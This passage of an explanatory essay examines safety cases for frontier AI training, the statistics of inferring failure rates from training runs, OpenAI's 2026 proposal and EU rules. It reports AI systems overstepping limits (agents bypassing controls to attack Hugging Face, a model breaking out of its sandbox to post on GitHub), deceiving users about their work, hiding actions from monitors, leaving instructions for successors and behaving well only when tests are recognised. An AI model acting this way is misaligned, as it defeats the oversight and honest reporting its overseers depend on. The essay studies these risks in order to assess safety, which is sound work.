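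Developers could repeat the method many times on small models and use the spread of results to predict what will happen with a large one. Deng and colleagues had some success when they fitted their simulator to models with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and predicted the behaviour of models with 4 billion. But models with 4 billion parameters are still small, and the researchers already knew how to detect the loopholes in their coding tasks.

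## Safety cases for AI models that rest on how they were trained

AI developers can test a new model directly before they release it, but they also want to use what they know about its training. Some now combine the two kinds of evidence in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

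A safety case for an AI model typically relies on showing that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try (Stelling, Murray et al., *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to sketch safety cases for future models because it expected the necessary evidence to change as models became more capable. For example, showing that a model can't write a working cyberattack is enough to rule out that harm, but once the model can write one, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on training that makes the model unlikely to attack anyone.

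### Prompts and training runs

An argument from the training method has five steps, and each needs different evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Each earlier model rarely misbehaved | Thousands of realistic prompts for each model |
| The method reliably produces such models | Many separate training runs |
| The method caused the low rate | Training runs with and without the method |
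| The developer trained the new model the same way | A comparison of data, rewards and procedure |
| The new model will behave in use as it does in tests | A sample of real use |

Suppose a developer gives a model 30,000 realistic prompts and it never misbehaves. The formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence that this model misbehaves on fewer than one prompt in 10,000. If the developer trains eight models by the same method and all eight pass the same test, it has run 240,000 prompts but observed only eight training runs. By the formula for counting good systems, up to 31% of the models the method produces could still be bad.

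Ten times as many prompts per model would support a stricter definition of a good model, but the limit would still be 31%. Lowering it to 5% would require 59 good models, which is probably more than any developer will train at full scale without changing the method. If one of the eight models were bad, the limit would rise to 47%.

Even eight may be an overcount, because successive models often share a base model, the model that developers start from in post-training. If the eight came from only two base models, and everything that mattered was settled in the base model, the developer would have only two independent observations, and the limit would be 78%. The effective number is probably between two and eight, since later training also affects behaviour.

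Models can also influence their successors. Developers use existing models to write training data and grade answers, so a flaw in one model can spread to the next. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace such uses of a misaligned model. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, including models that inserted instructions for future versions of themselves.

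Developers can get more training runs by using smaller models. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to gather evidence of alignment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Training 59 small models without a failure would support a 5% upper limit on the failure rate for small models. Applying that limit to a large model requires assuming that size doesn't change the failure rate.

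*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to doubt that small training runs reliably predict a larger model's risks. In earlier research, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, so something else could conceivably change a model's risks over a threefold increase. Although this example concerns an ability rather than a tendency to misbehave, a developer who relies on small runs should at least train models of several sizes and write down a prediction for the large one before training it.

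### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Two security incidents gave OpenAI a pressing reason to hold back its largest run. In July 2026, its AI agents bypassed internal controls and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express article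 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment.

The technical part of the case covers three things:

- **Alignment.** People and AI agents review the training data and repair tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Developers track how often the model recognises tests, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide what it is doing.
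- **Containment.** The model runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Developers keep attacking the sandbox themselves to find gaps, and store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, that someone other than the safety case's author must look for flaws in it and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. The leader in charge of the run is held accountable for the case in their performance review. If someone discovers a problem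 that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the developer must be ready to pause every affected run.

Most of these requirements limit the damage from a badly behaved model rather than show that the training method won't produce one. This seems sensible when the record may contain only a handful of models. The requirement most relevant to the method is that, after a serious incident, researchers must find the cause by removing parts of the training or repeating it from an earlier point. These experiments compare training with and without a suspected cause, which ordinary testing of a finished model can't do.

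Safeguards can also make the training method look better than it is. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants developers to count an incident as soon as a model tries or intends to misbehave, even if something stops it. If a model tries to escape its sandbox 20 times and the sandbox holds every time, a record of escapes will show none, and a reader may credit the training rather than the sandbox. The Therac-20's interlocks hid a software fault in the same way. To make claims about its training method, a developer needs to count attempts.

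Mowshowitz considers the proposal a large improvement on current practice but doubts that even the whole proposal would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One reason for caution is that everyone with a veto works for the developer, although OpenAI does propose giving auditors enough access to check the case. British nuclear inspectors go further and expect a team independent of the supplier to examine the finished system.

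OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after publishing the proposal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI wrote in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage.

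### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, in early September 2026. Later that month, it cancelled the release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what researchers found in internal tests.

Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, sometimes misleading users about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority more often, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

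An assessor who relied on the predecessor's clearance would have expected the new model to be fit for release, since the same company had built it only weeks later. The outcome supports testing every model, even one that seems similar to the last. It is weaker evidence about the training method, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what it changed between the two models. OpenAI said it hopes to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests that the company blames the later training for the problem, or at least thinks that later training can fix it.

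OpenAI may have changed the data, rewards or graders in a way that made the model worse. In that case, the old method's record still stands, but it never applied to the new model. Alternatively, the method may have been essentially the same and this run turned out badly, as repeated runs of a method sometimes do. The new model then belongs in the record. If the method had previously produced eight good models, adding this bad one would raise the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of bad models from 31% to 43%.

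Whether to call this a failure also depends on what counts as the method. If the method includes the tests before release, it worked, because the tests caught a bad model. Suppose 20% of a developer's trained models are bad and its tests catch 80% of those. Then about 5% of the models it releases will be bad. To estimate that 5%, an assessor needs to know how many models the developer shelved and how many bad ones it released by mistake. The assessor can't get either number from a list of released models with no known problems.

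The tests can also miss a bad model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. It was told to post some results only on the company's Slack. Instead, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour.

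The sandbox had a good record partly because earlier models gave up easily. Ariane 4's software had a good record for a similar reason, since the rocket's horizontal speed never got high enough to trigger the fault. A developer that trains a model to be more persistent should therefore expect the old record to be weaker evidence about both the model and the sandbox.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the safeguards work on problems OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence that they would work on new ones.

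### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

European rules allow a developer to reuse some evidence from one model for the next. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the act's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with the code.

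The code's chapter on safety and security (2025) lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer must know enough about its design and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

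- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in the models' design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. It still has to assess the risk itself.

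The argument that a new model is safe because it resembles one already assessed is narrower than an argument from a method's record, because it relies on a single earlier model. It also doesn't require the developer to have used the same training method. The comparison is reasonable for dangerous abilities. If the old model couldn't help anyone make a weapon and the new one knows no more about biology, the old assessment probably still applies.

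It works less well for tendencies such as deception. GPT-6.1 Astra would presumably fail the comparison for any risk that deception makes worse, but only because OpenAI ran the tests that revealed the difference. A developer that tested less would find fewer differences, so it could meet the last condition more easily. The exemption also leaves out outside evaluators, who are the people most likely to notice what the developer missed.

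Small increases in risk can also go unnoticed. If two models each answer 1,000 benchmark questions and get about half right, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a real increase of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. A developer that compared each model only with the one before could miss five such increases in a row, a total of 10 points. Comparing each new model with the first one that was fully assessed would be safer.

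A developer could also guard against such drift by setting an absolute limit on the risk it will accept, but few have done so clearly. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and several measured risk relative to their competitors. The scores reflect what the companies wrote down, so some may do better in practice. But an outsider can't check whether a series of "similarly safe" models has crossed an unwritten limit.

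### Objections from safety engineers

Some safety engineers doubt that AI developers are making safety cases in the usual sense. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the work on AI with established practice in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. In those industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI literature is instead about whether a finished model is safe to deploy.

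They mainly object that the answer then depends on the developer having failed to find anything wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development. Firing birds into an engine is one of many checks, and nobody would certify an engine on it alone. For an AI model, the corresponding decisions include what data to leave out, which behaviour to reward and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

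Feakins and colleagues also find technical mistakes. One published example of an AI safety case supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no argument that the evidence is enough. Another proposal would turn safety cases into fixed standards, although regulators adopted safety cases partly to avoid fixed standards. They fear that the result will be "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the developer has already made.

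They argue that if AI developers borrow the name without the techniques, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI. This seems right. Aviation's safety record, for example, is no reason for passengers to trust an industry that has adopted only the name.

Proponents had anticipated part of the criticism. AISI defines a safety case as an argument about a particular training or deployment context, and Buhl and colleagues say that a case can cover development, including design, training and fine-tuning. Feakins and colleagues criticise Clymer and colleagues' framework for concentrating on deployment, but Clymer and colleagues had noted that developers could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues reply that these remarks remain undeveloped. OpenAI's September proposal answers the criticism more directly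 because it applies to the training run itself, though it leaves deployment to be addressed elsewhere.

Proponents can also argue that AI is different enough to need new methods. Stelling and colleagues borrow heavily from older industries but point out that those industries learned gradually from accidents. AI developers may not be able to do the same if the first serious accident is irreversible, and a model might hide its abilities during tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new but think the lessons of established practice still apply. They particularly object to a suggestion by Hilton and colleagues, who are also proponents, that arguments about organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems.

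The critique is strongest as an objection to relying on final tests alone. It is less clear how much evidence about training decisions would add. Habli argued in 2010 that there is a large gap between following a good process and achieving a low failure rate. A careful account of how a developer chose its training data doesn't close that gap by itself. The account becomes useful when experiments show the effects of those choices. For example, a developer might remove a suspect set of examples, retrain several small models and find that deception falls each time.

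Independent checks of such experiments would also help, but they seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and only Navaie classified the papers, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check still reaches only about 28%.

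### What a failure rate means for such a model

Tests that match real use give a fair estimate of an ordinary program's failure rate, because the program does the same thing with the same inputs whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Its failure rate in service is still well defined, since someone could in principle check every conversation and count the failures. But prompts that the model detects as tests are not a sample of real use, even if they cover the same subjects in the right proportions.

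Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If it passes 30,000 prompts, only about 3,000 of them provide evidence about how it behaves in use. The developer can then be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 1 in 1,000 real prompts, instead of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the results put no upper limit on how often it misbehaves in use. An assessor who thinks there is a 1% chance that it recognises every test can't reduce that chance by running more tests of the same kind.

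Navaie claims more broadly that no finite set of tests can establish a failure probability for a general-purpose model, because there is no limit to what people can ask it. As stated, this goes too far, because a random sample of real conversations gives a valid limit on the failure rate however many other conversations are possible, just as a poll of 1,000 people works as well in a large country as in a small one. But it is difficult to get a random sample of future use, when users will try new things and some will deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

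Published incidents alone don't show how often models misbehave. OpenAI warned that its reports of misbehaviour describe individual cases and aren't evidence of frequency. An assessor also needs the number of sessions, because six incidents would be alarming in 1,000 sessions but reassuring in a billion.

An average rate can also hide the worst risk if copies of a model misbehave together. Imagine 1,000 agents that each break a rule on one day in 1,000. If they do so independently, about one agent breaks the rule each day, and a 100-day trial will reveal about 100 violations. If they all respond to the same rare trigger, all 1,000 break the rule on the same day, about once every 1,000 days. The average rate is the same, but the trial has a 90% chance of revealing no violations. OpenAI's agents coordinated in the Hugging Face attack, so an assessor should not treat copies as independent without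 good evidence.

OpenAI responds to these problems by releasing models in stages and relying on different protections at each one. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, with no live internet access. The model's own alignment becomes more important as OpenAI gives more people access, first its employees and then the public. As with a fleet of driverless cars that grows slowly, OpenAI may discover a bad model while it can still do little damage.

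However, the calculations for such a fleet assume that each car's behaviour stays the same as more cars are added. A model that misbehaves only when it has something to gain might be harmless throughout a restricted trial but not once it has wider access. Months of good behaviour without internet access would then be weak evidence of how it would behave online. A developer could partly test for this by giving the model convincing but fake opportunities to misbehave during the trial, such as a password that appears to unlock a live system, and counting how often it tries to use them.
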